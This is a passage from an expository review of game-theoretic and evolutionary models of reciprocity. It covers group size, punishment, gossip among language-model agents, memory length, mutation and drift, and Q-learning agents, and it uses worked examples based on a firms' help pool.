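A stronger response would deter A, but r must still be below 1 for the group to recover. Each firm's shortfall makes up 1/(n − 1) of the average for each of the other n − 1 firms, so the group's total shortfall is multiplied by r every month, whatever the group's size. Two firms can choose any r between a third and 1, while twenty firms have only a very narrow range to choose from, and no r works for them if δ = 0.9.

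### Threshold rules

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published the best-known model of this problem in 1988. In their model, groups form at random from a large population and play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with n players. A reciprocator cooperates in the first round, and after that only if enough of the others cooperated in the previous round. According to Henrich and Boyd's summary of the result in *Why People Punish Defectors* (2001), natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless the members are close relatives.

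The firms' pool shows why. Take the strictest threshold, where a firm helps only if every other member helped last month. One defector then ends all cooperation after the first month. If everyone else follows this rule, a firm has no reason to defect when δ ≥ c/b, so group size makes no difference. It matters a great deal, however, when the rule is still spreading. If a share p of the population follows it, a reciprocator's partners are all reciprocators with probability pⁿ⁻¹. Reciprocators do better than defectors only if

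pⁿ⁻¹ × δ(b − c)/(1 − δ) > c.

At b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, reciprocators must already make up 6% of the population to spread in groups of 2, 49% in groups of 5 and 86% in groups of 20.

People also cooperate less in larger groups even when the minimum δ stays the same. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) found this in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, where they varied the number of players but fixed the payoffs for full cooperation, full defection, and being the only defector or the only cooperator. They attribute the drop to players being less certain what the others will do, which fits the rising value of p.

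Mistakes add to the difficulty, as *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* notes. If each move goes wrong 1% of the time, two players can expect the first mistake after about 50 rounds, five players after about 20, and twenty players after five or six. Under the strictest rule, a single mistake ends cooperation.

A more lenient threshold tolerates defectors as well as slips. If firms keep helping as long as most of the others do, a lone defector gets 3 a month, whereas it would get only 2 if it helped. Defectors can therefore spread until the population settles at a mixture of defectors and conditional helpers. In *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014) compare this with public radio in the United States, which a small fraction of listeners pay for.

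They also work out when a threshold rule can spread from very low numbers. That requires cooperators to meet one another more often than chance, which happens if people tend to stay in the group where they were born. Let R be the average relatedness within groups, θ the fraction of members who must cooperate, and T the number of rounds. A cooperator gains v per round when the threshold is just met and loses s per round when almost nobody else cooperates. With L = −ln(1 − θ), the rule can spread if R is above roughly

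L / (ln((T − 1)v/s) + L).

For T = 100, v = 2 and s = 1, the required relatedness is 2% at a threshold of 10%, 9% at 40%, and 23% at 80%. For comparison, first cousins are related by 12.5%. So lenient rules get started easily but leave many free riders, while strict rules can support nearly full cooperation but rarely get started.

These figures are more favourable than the 1988 model implied. In the published version of the paper, Schonmann and Boyd (2016) explain that earlier models did not account for how relatives cluster. If two members of a group share a gene by descent, other members probably share it too, so groups with enough cooperators are more common than in those models.

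### Graded contributions

Takezawa and Price objected to a different assumption, that members either cooperate fully or not at all. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* lets players vary their contributions continuously. Reciprocators could then take over from a much wider range of starting shares of the population, and this range grew as contributions returned more to each member. In the abstract of a talk on this work, Takezawa reports that responding linearly to the others' average contribution makes reciprocity more likely to evolve, even in randomly formed groups of more than 100.

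Suppose, for example, that 20 players contribute tokens, each token pays 0.5 to every member including the contributor, and δ = 0.9. Under the strictest threshold rule, reciprocators can spread only if they start as at least 77% of the population. If they instead open with a full contribution and then copy the others' average, they need only 53%. One defector no longer ends cooperation at once, so the reciprocators in a mixed group keep benefiting from one another while their contributions decline.

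But this example favors reciprocators, because a token that costs its owner 0.5 gives the other nineteen players a total of 9.5. In the firms' pool, a day of help is worth only three times its cost, however many firms share it. Copying the average therefore fails to deter defection in that pool when n = 20 and δ = 0.9. Even if every other firm copies, a lone defector earns a total of 20.4, while each firm in a fully cooperative group earns 20. A weaker response, like the partial matching common in public-goods experiments, would deter defection even less.

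Takezawa and Price also found that graded reciprocators can realistically invade a population of defectors only when contributions return close to the maximum. *Super-Additive Cooperation* reports more generally that repeated interaction doesn't reliably support cooperation when actions vary continuously, because of a strategy called ambiguous reciprocity that earlier models had usually ruled out.

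### Small groups and long memories

A longer memory might make up for a diluted response. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, found that memory does help cooperation to evolve, but mainly in small groups. (They published a revised version in 2016.)

In their game, a contribution costs C and produces B, which all n members, including the contributor, share equally. Players from a population of N meet in every possible group of n, for infinitely many rounds. A rule depends on how many times the player cooperated in the last k rounds and how many times the others did in total. It has ((n − 1)k + 1)(k + 1) entries, which is 4 for n = 2 and k = 1, and 52 for n = 5 and k = 3.

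Stewart and Plotkin call a cooperative rule robust if it can resist invasion by any rule that doesn't sustain cooperation. They calculated the shares of cooperative and defecting rules that are robust, and checked the results by testing a million random rules against 100,000 random invaders. In two-player games, the balance shifted towards cooperation as memory length increased. When players remembered only one round, it shifted towards defection as group size increased.

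Part of the reason is that punishment is weaker in larger groups. Its effect is multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1), where N is the population size and n is the group size. In a population of 100, this factor is 0.99 for pairs and 0.81 for groups of twenty. It reaches zero when the whole population plays in one group. Everyone then receives the same benefit in every round, so a player who contributes less than the others always finishes ahead of them, however they respond. The only robust cooperative rules left resemble tit for tat, and they break down when players make mistakes.

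Stewart and Plotkin also let memory evolve in populations of ten, with B = 1.2 and C = 1. All players started with one round of memory. In two-player games, defectors dominated at first, but memories lengthened and cooperators replaced them. When all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations and defectors stayed dominant. Longer memories spread in the two-player games because they made rules better at invading others, even though a robust rule with a short memory resists every invader just as well.

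This comparison exaggerates the effect of group size. With two players, a contributor gets back 0.6 of each unit contributed, for a net loss of 0.4, and the other player gains 0.6. With ten players, the contributor loses 0.88 and the others gain 1.08 in total, which is a smaller gain relative to the loss. A group of ten was also the entire population, the extreme case in which punishment has no effect. The benefit of memory is uncertain too, because Glynatsi and colleagues found that rules that only count cooperative moves gained little from a longer memory window.

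### Punishing the group or the offender

A rule that responds to the others' total contributions treats four lapses by one member the same as one lapse by each of four members. If the firms can instead see who withheld help and cut what they send to that firm alone, the pool works like a set of separate pairs. If A withholds a day, each of the others withholds r/(n − 1) days from A, so A loses rb in total. Deterrence again requires r ≥ c/b, whatever the size of the group.

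The next table shows what each firm loses if A withholds one day by mistake and every firm, including A, then follows the linear rule with r = 0.8.

| | A's loss | Loss for each other firm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 firms respond to the average | 0.83 | 2.29 |
| 5 firms respond to each partner separately | 3.89 | 1.53 |
| 20 firms respond to the average | −0.56 (a gain) | 0.56 |
| 20 firms respond to each partner separately | 3.89 | 0.32 |

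The group as a whole loses 10 in every row, because the mistake removes five days of help with a net value of 2 each. The rows differ in who bears the loss. When firms respond to the average, B cuts its help because of A, C then reacts to B's cut as well as A's, and firms that did nothing wrong punish one another. Each innocent firm in the group of five loses almost three times as much as A, and in the group of twenty A profits from its own mistake. All-or-none rules would at least end the punishment after a fixed time, but they too withdraw help from everyone.

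When members can't cut off one person's benefits, they can impose a separate penalty. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a punisher gives up a small amount of payoff to reduce a defector's payoff by a larger amount. If defecting saves 1 unit and each punisher takes away 0.25, the gain is canceled by four punishers, who make up 80% of a group of five but only 20% of a group of twenty. Because penalties aimed at the offender add up, a larger group needs a smaller share of punishers, whereas responses to the group's average behavior become more diluted as the group grows.

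Punishing others lowers a member's own payoff, so members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than punishers, and punishers may disappear. Henrich and Boyd argue that a slight tendency to copy the majority can prevent this. When nearly everyone cooperates, punishers only have to punish occasional mistakes, so they lose little. If 1% of intended contributions fail and a punisher loses half as much as the member punished, copying the majority needs only about 0.5% of the weight in how people learn, with the rest going to copying the successful. Without punishment, copying the majority would need more than half the weight to sustain cooperation.

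Punishers can also lose less by acting together. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, point out that people often gang up on free riders when it is worthwhile, whereas most models had assumed that each punisher acts alone. In their model, members punish only if enough others will join in. A modest number of punishers can then make nearly everyone contribute, which avoids the choice between strict and lenient thresholds.

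### Using what a partner did to others

In a large population, a firm may rarely meet the same partner twice, so it may never be able to punish the partner itself. It can still respond to how that partner treated others, which *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* calls indirect reciprocity. (In generalized reciprocity, a player responds to how others in general have treated it.) In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) showed that natural selection can favour helping those who have helped others, even if the same two individuals never meet again.

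This only works if information about past behaviour reaches future partners. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether agents built on language models could spread it through gossip. In each round, the experimenters paired two agents at random, and no pair met twice. One agent, the donor, could accept a loss to give the other a larger benefit. The recipient then sent a public message about the donor in its own words, using one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The experimenters prompted every agent to pursue its own long-term interest.

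If nobody can learn how a donor behaved towards others, refusing is the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues prove that with truthful gossip, cooperation is also an equilibrium when δ ≥ c/b, the same condition as for two firms. The main tests used a discount factor of 0.99. The table shows how often donors helped in the version with no fixed end, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
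|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models, although the three lowest figures varied widely between runs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show whether newer models would behave the same way. Each agent had only about four chances to donate per run, so they also don't show whether cooperation would last. Theory predicts no cooperation when the game has a known end. In that case, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, while some chat models continued to help.

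Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always refused to help and never gossiped. The others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated, a targeted response that is impossible when agents respond only to group averages. In another test, two defectors praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the two defectors because the honest agents compared the gossip with their own experience.

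When recipients could gossip only by sending a 0 or a 1, with no agreed meaning, cooperation dropped sharply. Even after the experimenters specified that 1 was good and 0 was bad, several models cooperated less than they had with messages in ordinary language.

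## Populations, longer memory and abrupt shifts

A firm that sees others doing better may copy how they deal with partners, and occasionally a firm tries something new. Most of the evolutionary simulations described so far repeat these two steps many times. In such a population, even a rule that no partner can exploit may disappear.

### Imitation, mutation and drift

In a common version of the model, a randomly chosen player, the learner, compares its payoff with that of another player, the role model. It copies the role model's rule with probability

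1 / (1 + e^(−βg)),

where g is how much more the role model earned and β is the strength of selection. With a small probability μ, the mutation rate, the learner instead picks a new rule at random. If the role model earned 0.1 more per round, the learner copies it 52% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 10 and almost always at β = 100.

If two rules earn the same, copying favors neither. The number of players using each rule then changes at random until one rule disappears, a process biologists call drift. In a population of N players, a single newcomer's rule has a 1 in N chance of eventually taking over if it earns exactly as much as everyone else's.

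A population can lose a partner strategy in this way, because unconditional cooperators do just as well while everyone cooperates.

### From defection to cooperation and back

The table shows the total payoff for each of three rules in a relationship that lasts ten rounds on average, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9.

| | Against always defect | Against tit for tat | Against always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
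| Always defect | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| Tit for tat | −1 | 20 | 20 |
| Always cooperate | −10 | 20 | 20 |

In a population of defectors, a lone tit-for-tat player does slightly worse than the rest. But tit-for-tat players do better than defectors once they make up 6% of the population, the threshold calculated earlier for groups of two. In a small population they can reach that share by chance, and tit for tat then takes over.

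Now everyone cooperates, so unconditional cooperators earn the same 20 as tit-for-tat players and can spread by drift. They may even have an advantage. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that tit for tat is more sophisticated, so using it may reduce a player's payoff. When unconditional cooperators exceed 63% of the population, a defector earns more than 20 on average, so defection returns.

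Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found this cycle in finite populations with these three rules. Always defecting is the only strict Nash equilibrium of the three, meaning that any player who switches from it does worse. Yet the population can spend almost all its time at tit for tat. The long-run cooperation rate depends on how long the population stays at each stage, as well as on which stages are stable.

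The same cycle can occur with generous rules. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024) simulated players who could choose any reactive-1 rule. Rules close to tit for tat replaced defectors, and the population then drifted towards overlooking more defections. Defectors could return once the share of defections that players overlooked exceeded 1 − c/(δb). This limit is also 63% in the example, because a defector gains as much from partners who each overlook 63% of defections as from a population in which 63% of players overlook all of them.

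### What slows the drift

Unconditional cooperators can harm cooperation more than extra defectors do. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) studied populations whose members could always defect, play generous tit for tat or always cooperate. When they replaced the always-cooperate strategy with a second copy of always defect, cooperation was high at every sufficiently low mutation rate.

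More frequent mutation can also protect cooperation, partly by keeping a few defectors in the population. Suppose 1% of players always defect. In a long relationship, an unconditional cooperator then earns about 0.01 less per round than a tit-for-tat player. At β = 1, a learner comparing the two would copy tit for tat 50.2% of the time, which barely slows the drift. At β = 100, the figure would be 73%.

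This protection seems to require a large population. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak measured how long simulated populations stayed cooperative when cooperating was costly. With 100 players, cooperative periods got shorter as mutations became more frequent. With 500 or 1,000 players, they stayed the same length or got longer, up to a limit. Nowak's explanation is that a large population can hold a mixture of different reciprocators, which drifts more slowly towards unconditional cooperation.

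At β = 100, populations of 1,000 cooperated nearly all the time when the mutation rate μ was between 0.5% and 5%. Below 0.01%, they defected more often than they cooperated, because mutation took a long time to produce a rule like tit for tat. Above 5%, new rules arrived too fast for selection to sort them. Under favourable settings, cooperation remained high even when the cost was 99.7% of the benefit. By contrast, Tkadlec and colleagues found that when mutations were very rare, memory-1 players cooperated little if the cost exceeded half the benefit.

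In Nowak's populations, each entry in a new rule had a one-in-three chance of being almost 0 and a one-in-three chance of being almost 1, so rules like tit for tat appeared fairly often. Drawing the entries evenly between 0 and 1 made the process much less effective.

### When everyone has a longer memory

Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, asked how large b/c must be for players to cooperate more than half the time. Their players form a network, play only with their neighbours and copy only their neighbours. Selection is very weak and mutations are very rare. The threshold is

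(Lτ + 1) / (τ + L),

where τ is the threshold for a single-round game on the same network and L depends on the rules available. When τ is very large, so that cooperation in a single round is practically hopeless, the threshold is close to L. The table shows results for endless games without errors, in which each rule's entries must be 0 or 1.

| Rules available | L | Required b/c when τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
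| One round only | | 10 |
| Reactive-1 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Memory-1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

L keeps falling as players remember more rounds, and it is lower for memory-n rules than for reactive-n rules. A longer memory helps less, or even hurts, when relationships are short, because players then have little history to use.

Errors can remove the benefit of reciprocity. There are only four reactive-1 rules with entries of 0 or 1: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and anti-tit-for-tat. For players limited to these rules, L becomes infinite at any error rate above zero in an endless game. With errors, two tit-for-tat players cooperate half the time, and so do two anti-tit-for-tat players, so the spread of tit for tat no longer raises cooperation. Memory-1 rules keep some of their advantage when errors are rare, but reactive-1 rules do better at higher error rates.

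Nowak's study of the prisoner's dilemma and three milder dilemmas suggests that one round of memory is often enough. With 1,000 players and μ = 1%, memory-1 populations reached the highest possible payoff in every prisoner's dilemma tested. A second round of memory helped mainly in snowdrift games, where the best reply is the opposite of the partner's move.

Suppose two players each get 1 if both help and nothing if neither does. If only one helps, the helper gets 1.5 and the other gets 2. Together they do best when exactly one helps each round, averaging 1.75 each. They can swap roles every round or keep the same roles for long periods. Memory-1 populations tend to evolve rules that keep the roles fixed, but the efficient version of such a rule is not stable. In this game, the version that takes over refuses to help after any round in which both players did the same thing. A mistake can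 therefore leave a pair stuck with neither helping, and pairs spend about half their time that way. Once everyone uses this rule, players who swap roles cannot invade, but memory-2 populations avoided this outcome.

A memory of two rounds also helped in many more games when every probability of cooperating had to be close to 0 or 1. Memory-1 rules of this kind did poorly in most games, including the prisoner's dilemma, whereas memory-2 rules reached the highest payoff in all of them. One round of memory is enough for Nowak's populations partly because players can respond with intermediate probabilities, as generous tit for tat does.

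Another way to study longer memory is adaptive dynamics, which follows a population whose members all use nearly the same rule. New rules differ only slightly from the current one, and the population moves in the direction that would raise a newcomer's payoff fastest. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024) prove in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* that every evolutionary path in the donation game has a counterpart that runs backwards in time, however many rounds players remember. Each rule that attracts nearby populations therefore has a counterpart that repels them.

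In *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N* (2026), Balabanova and colleagues also studied players who take turns to move. When players remember one round, two quantities stay constant throughout evolution, whatever the payoffs, so a population can't reach most rules from a given starting point. The researchers conjecture that taking turns makes less difference as memory grows, because the partner's latest move becomes a smaller part of what players know. These results describe the possible paths of evolution but don't establish that longer memory leads to more cooperation.

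### When different memories compete

In all these comparisons, everyone in a population has the same memory, but *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) paired players with different memories. A memory-1 player could use any memory-1 rule, a reactive player any reactive-1 rule, and an unconditional player only a fixed chance of cooperating. From time to time, one player tried a random new rule of its own type and tended to keep it if it gave a higher payoff. The table shows average payoffs at b = 1, c = 0.6 and β = 10. Full cooperation would give each player 0.4.

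| Player | Against memory-1 | Against reactive | Against unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-1 | 0.154 | 0.106 | 0.047 |
| Reactive | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.099 |
| Unconditional | 0.187 | 0.121 | 0.066 |

Two memory-1 players earn more than two players of either other type. But in a population of memory-1 players, a reactive newcomer earns 0.184 while the others earn 0.154. Reactive players therefore spread until everyone is reactive and earns 0.140. Schmid and colleagues call this a memory dilemma because it has the same form as the prisoner's dilemma. They found a similar result when memory-2 players competed with memory-1 players.

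Press and Dyson argued that longer memory gives no advantage against a fixed opponent, but it can be a disadvantage here, where both sides learn. Schmid and colleagues suggest that when cooperation is hard to sustain, players benefit from switching quickly to defection, and that players with short memories learn to defect sooner. An unconditional player needs only one cooperation probability near 0, whereas a memory-1 player needs several. This may also explain why short memories kept their advantage when new entries were more likely to be near 0 or 1.

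The outcome depends heavily on selection strength. At β = 1, unconditional players beat reactive and memory-1 players at every value of c tested. At β = 100, reactive players beat the other two types, although their lead over memory-1 players was often small (0.402 to 0.377 at c = 0.2). Memory-1 players beat the other two types only at β = 1,000 and when c was low. Stronger selection makes players less likely to abandon a good rule by chance, so it is more worthwhile to spend time finding one.

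These results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, even though both studies include weak selection. Sun and colleagues compared populations with different memory lengths, while Schmid and colleagues let memory lengths compete within a population. A longer memory can benefit a population even when no member gains by acquiring one. Longer memories did spread in Stewart and Plotkin's two-player simulations, where memory and rules evolved together. Schmid and colleagues instead let players learn for a long time before memory could change, so a new memory length spread according to its average payoff over that period.

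### Remembering payoffs

Players also need memory to decide whom to copy. In most models, players compare average payoffs over every round with every partner, even if they can remember only one round when choosing a move. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe tested what happens when players compare only their payoffs from the last round.

In a population of generous tit-for-tat players, the others almost always earned b − c in that round. A lone defector earned b if its partner had just cooperated and 0 otherwise. With very strong selection, players copy the defector in the first case and the defector copies them in the second. Cooperation is therefore stable only if the partner cooperates less than half the time, which in a large population requires

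q < 1 − 1/(2δ),

where q is the share of defections that players overlook. The size of b and c no longer matters. In long relationships, players can overlook at most half of all defections, whereas with full payoff memory they could overlook two thirds at b/c = 3 and nine tenths at b/c = 10.

If players average their last two payoffs, a defector whose partner cooperated in only one of those rounds averages b/2. This is less than b − c when b is more than twice c, so the defector looks successful only if its partner cooperated both times. In long relationships, that happens less than half the time if q² < 1/2, so the limit on q rises to about 71%.

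The next table shows how often players cooperated in simulations of populations of 100 with β = 1 and δ = 0.999.

| Payoffs remembered | b/c = 3 | b/c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Last round with one partner | 37% | 51% |
| Last round with each of two partners | 50% | 86% |
| Last two rounds with one partner | 49% | 85% |
| Last two rounds with each of two partners | 50% | 91% |
| All rounds with everyone | 52% | 98% |

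With full payoff memory, it took an average of 159 new rules before one displaced permanent defection, compared with 798 when players remembered only one payoff. Stronger selection increased cooperation with full memory but reduced it when players remembered only one payoff, because it made them react more strongly to a single lucky or unlucky round. When selection was very weak, payoff memory made hardly any difference.

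### Three kinds of abrupt shift

Cooperation in these models often appears or collapses suddenly. Such a shift can mean any of three things.

- There are two stable outcomes. At the same parameter values, a population can settle at either one, and a threshold separates the starting points that lead to each.
- An outcome loses its stability. When a parameter passes a critical value, populations near that outcome start to move away from it instead of returning.
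- There is a phase transition in the strict sense. As the population becomes infinitely large, the long-run average of some quantity, such as the cooperation rate, comes to have a jump or a kink at a critical parameter value.

In the capped pair of firms, the usual level of help lost stability at r = 1 and two stable levels appeared. Populations of memory-1 and reactive players can also have two stable outcomes. At β = 1,000 and c/b = 0.4, Schmid and colleagues found that either type could take over, depending on the initial mix.

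*Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) calculates exact thresholds of both kinds. Each agent has a plan of m moves and, after completing it, repeats the last move for ever. Two agents follow their plans until their moves differ, and then both start again from the beginning. Agents check only whether their moves still match, so m is not a memory window. The population is infinitely large, and a plan spreads whenever it earns more than average.

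With Axelrod's payoffs, an agent who always cooperates does badly, because a defector can earn 5 in the first round, restart and do it again. Cooperation can survive only after a "hazing period" of mutual defection. For m = 3, the only stable plans are DDD and DDC. An agent who betrays a DDC partner in the third round gains 2 immediately but must then repeat the two rounds of defection.

If γ is the discount factor, DDD wins when it is more than

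2(γ + γ²) − 2

times as common as DDC at the start, and DDC wins when it is less common than that. At γ = 0.9 the threshold is 1.42, and about 41% of all possible starting mixes lead to permanent defection. When γ falls below 0.618, the expression becomes negative and DDC is no longer stable. Every population that starts with some of each plan then ends in defection. For very long plans, this critical value falls to 0.5.

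Longer plans also reduce the share of starting mixes that lead to permanent defection. With γ = 0.9 and m = 7, that share is at most 13%. But most populations then settle on a longer hazing period than they need, so they cooperate later than they could. Accidental restarts undo some of the benefit of longer plans. If a pair restarts with probability ε even when its moves match, no cooperative plan is stable once ε reaches 0.5, however patient the agents are.

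A finite population can cross a threshold by chance, without any change in the parameters, as the cycle of defection and cooperation shows. With a constant supply of mutations, the population visits every stage repeatedly, so its long-run cooperation rate doesn't depend on where it started and changes smoothly with the parameters. To show a strict phase transition, researchers would need to simulate increasingly large populations and check that the change keeps getting sharper at the same critical value. A phase diagram that only marks where players cooperate and where they defect is not enough evidence.

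In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) describe a change of this less certain kind as "reminiscent of a phase transition". They simulated 1,024 memory-1 players on a grid, each playing its eight neighbours. In every round, new players replaced a random 1% of the population, so a pair stayed together for about 50 rounds on average. New players inherited their rules from successful ones, and each entry in those rules mutated with probability μ.

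When new players inherited from a neighbour, cooperation was more common than defection if μ was below about 2.5%. The critical value was about 1.5% when they could inherit from anyone on the grid. Faster replacement also favoured defection. Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that both changes make players' adapted expectations of others less reliable.

The results show little sign of two stable outcomes. At μ = 0.5%, populations that started from each of the 16 deterministic memory-1 rules all evolved towards the same mixture of responses. When Iliopoulos and colleagues moved μ back and forth across the critical value, cooperation rose and fell with it each time. They report only one grid size, so a strict phase transition remains unproven. Their critical value is the point where cooperative and defective play are equally common, and a gradual change would also have such a point.

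Cooperation survived more mutations per player with two rounds of memory than with one. But a memory-2 player has 21 entries that can mutate, compared with 5 for a memory-1 player (including the first move), so at the same number of mutations per player, each memory-2 entry mutates about a quarter as often. Counting mutations per player also brings these results closer to Nowak's. A rate of 1.5% per entry changes about 7% of new memory-1 players, close to the 5% at which Nowak's populations of 1,000 stopped cooperating reliably.

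## Agents that learn to reciprocate

In most of the simulated populations described so far, players change their rules by copying others who earn more. A firm can also learn from its own results, by lending in some months, refusing in others, and doing more of whatever earns more. Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning. The agent receives a reward after each action and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action based on what the agent observes, to collect more reward over time. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, as δ does.

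### What the agent can observe

If B's policy uses no information about earlier months, A's choice now cannot affect B's future behavior, so A gains c every month by refusing. If A's policy also ignores the past, the same is true for B, and mutual refusal is the only stable outcome. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the general result that policies that ignore history can sustain only the equilibria of the single-round game. A single bit of memory is enough to escape this limit, because it can record whether the partner has ever defected, which is all that grim trigger needs to remember.

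A reported cooperation rate therefore depends on the agent's memory and discount factor at least as much as on how the agent learns. With Axelrod's payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the discount factor γ is at least 1/2, but tit for tat needs γ to be at least 2/3. (In the donation game, both thresholds are c/b.) At γ = 0.6, a player facing tit for tat gets a discounted total of 7.5 by always cooperating and 7.81 by defecting every second round. If one experiment finds defection at γ = 0.4 and another finds cooperation at γ = 0.6, the difference may have nothing to do with their algorithms. Garrido-Merchán adds that comparing an algorithm that remembers past rounds with one that doesn't mostly compares their memories.

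This limit applies to fixed policies. If an agent keeps learning, earlier rounds change its policy even if it can't observe them directly, so a partner can still influence it.

### Q-learning with one remembered round

In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation, of the total reward that will follow. With one remembered round there are four situations, because each firm either lent or refused last month, and two actions, so the table has eight entries. The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate and occasionally tries one at random. After each round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

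new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate, α, is between 0 and 1. The formula has the same form as the fading record described earlier, with λ = 1 − α, so the agent's estimates hold a fading record of payoffs even though it remembers only one round of moves. An experience loses half its weight after about seven more updates of the same entry when α = 0.1, and after one when α = 0.5.

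In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), two such agents played millions of rounds at many combinations of α and γ, with random moves 1% of the time. Their game was equivalent to a donation game with b = 1.2 and c = 0.2. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the resulting phase diagram, which has three regions.

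| Region | Learning rate (α) | Discount factor (γ) | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | High | Cooperate nearly always, using win-stay lose-shift |
| II | High | Mostly low | Defect nearly always |
| III | Low | Low | Switch between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, with low cooperation overall |

These regions are not phases in the strict sense, since two agents can't approach an infinitely large population.

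For this game, the formulas that Ding and colleagues derive for the edges of region I place it at

γ > 0.57 and α < 0.2 / (1.2 − γ²).

At γ = 0.9, for example, α must be below about 0.51.

The first limit comes from how an agent responds when its partner exploits it. If it retaliates under win-stay lose-shift, both get 0 for one round and 1 in every later round. If it tolerates the defection, its partner keeps defecting every second round, and the agent's payoffs alternate between 1 and −0.2. At γ = 0.9, retaliating is worth 9 and tolerating 4.3. At γ = 0.5, retaliating is worth 1 and tolerating 1.2, so the agent tolerates the defection. By the earlier formula c/(b − c), win-stay lose-shift is already an equilibrium in this game at γ = 0.2, so learners need to be much more patient to find it than to keep it.

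The second limit is harder to explain. Ding and colleagues derive it from the point at which one accidental defection by the victim is just enough to make the exploiter stop. However, a single bad experience changes a fast learner's estimates more, so by this argument alone cooperation should occur above the limit, but in the simulations it occurs below. The formula fits the edge of the region well, though it is still unclear why.

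Near the border between regions I and II, agents become more tolerant just before cooperation breaks down. One agent often cooperates steadily while the other defects every other round, so their payoffs are unequal. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) gives a similar map for Q-learners that also respond to reputation, and cooperation again emerges only when α is small and γ is large.

Longer memory does not necessarily destabilize cooperation between two learning agents. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners’ dilemma* (2021) identifies three two-round rules that are stable when both players learn, and proves that they remain stable when players can learn rules with longer memories. But more information can harm cooperation if it shows agents whom they can exploit. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in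 Shaping Cooperation* (2026), learning agents played their neighbours on a network. When agents could also see who their opponent was, defectors learned to pick out unconditional cooperators and avoid agents who retaliated. Longer histories of the opponent's moves reduced this problem.

### A rule discovered by learning

Researchers can also use learning to search for new rules. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, trained Q-learners with two rounds of memory in 20-round games with Axelrod's payoffs. The learners played one another and a set of well-known strategies, and tried to increase both their own payoff and their lead over the opponent. The result was a rule called memory-two bilateral reciprocity, or MTBR. *Exploring Dominant Strategies in Evolutionary Games*, a supplement to an earlier version of the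 work, lists its move in every situation. MTBR copies the partner's last move, with two exceptions:

- If it cooperated in the first round and the partner defected, it cooperates again in the second.
- If both players defected in each of the last two rounds, it cooperates.

Among seven established strategies, MTBR had the second-highest average payoff, just behind a strategy related to Gradual. In an evolving population that also contained eight strategies designed to control the opponent's payoff, MTBR took over and raised the average payoff from 2.900 to 2.938 points a round, out of a possible 3.

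The two exceptions matter so much because players in these tests chose their first move at random. Two tit-for-tat players never recover from a defection in the opening round, so they average 2.25 points a round over the four equally likely openings. Two MTBR players cooperate from the third round at the latest and average 2.94, the same as the population average after MTBR takes over. MTBR loses this advantage when tit for tat opens with cooperation, as it normally does.

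MTBR is worse at repairing later mistakes. If A defects by accident after a long run of cooperation, neither exception applies, and the players take turns defecting, just as under tit for tat. The next mistake by either player restores cooperation, sometimes after two rounds of mutual defection. A pair that makes rare mistakes therefore spends about half its time cooperating and half taking turns defecting, so its long-run cooperation rate is about 75%. That is higher than tit for tat's 50% but much lower than the 97% or more of the forgiving rules described earlier.

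This weakness is harder to see in short games. At an error rate of 1%, two players make an average of 0.4 mistakes in 20 rounds, and MTBR still dominated the population. At an error rate of 5%, they make an average of two mistakes, and MTBR shared the population with a generous form of tit for tat. Su and colleagues also ran 1,000-round games without errors, and MTBR took over in about 90% of runs.

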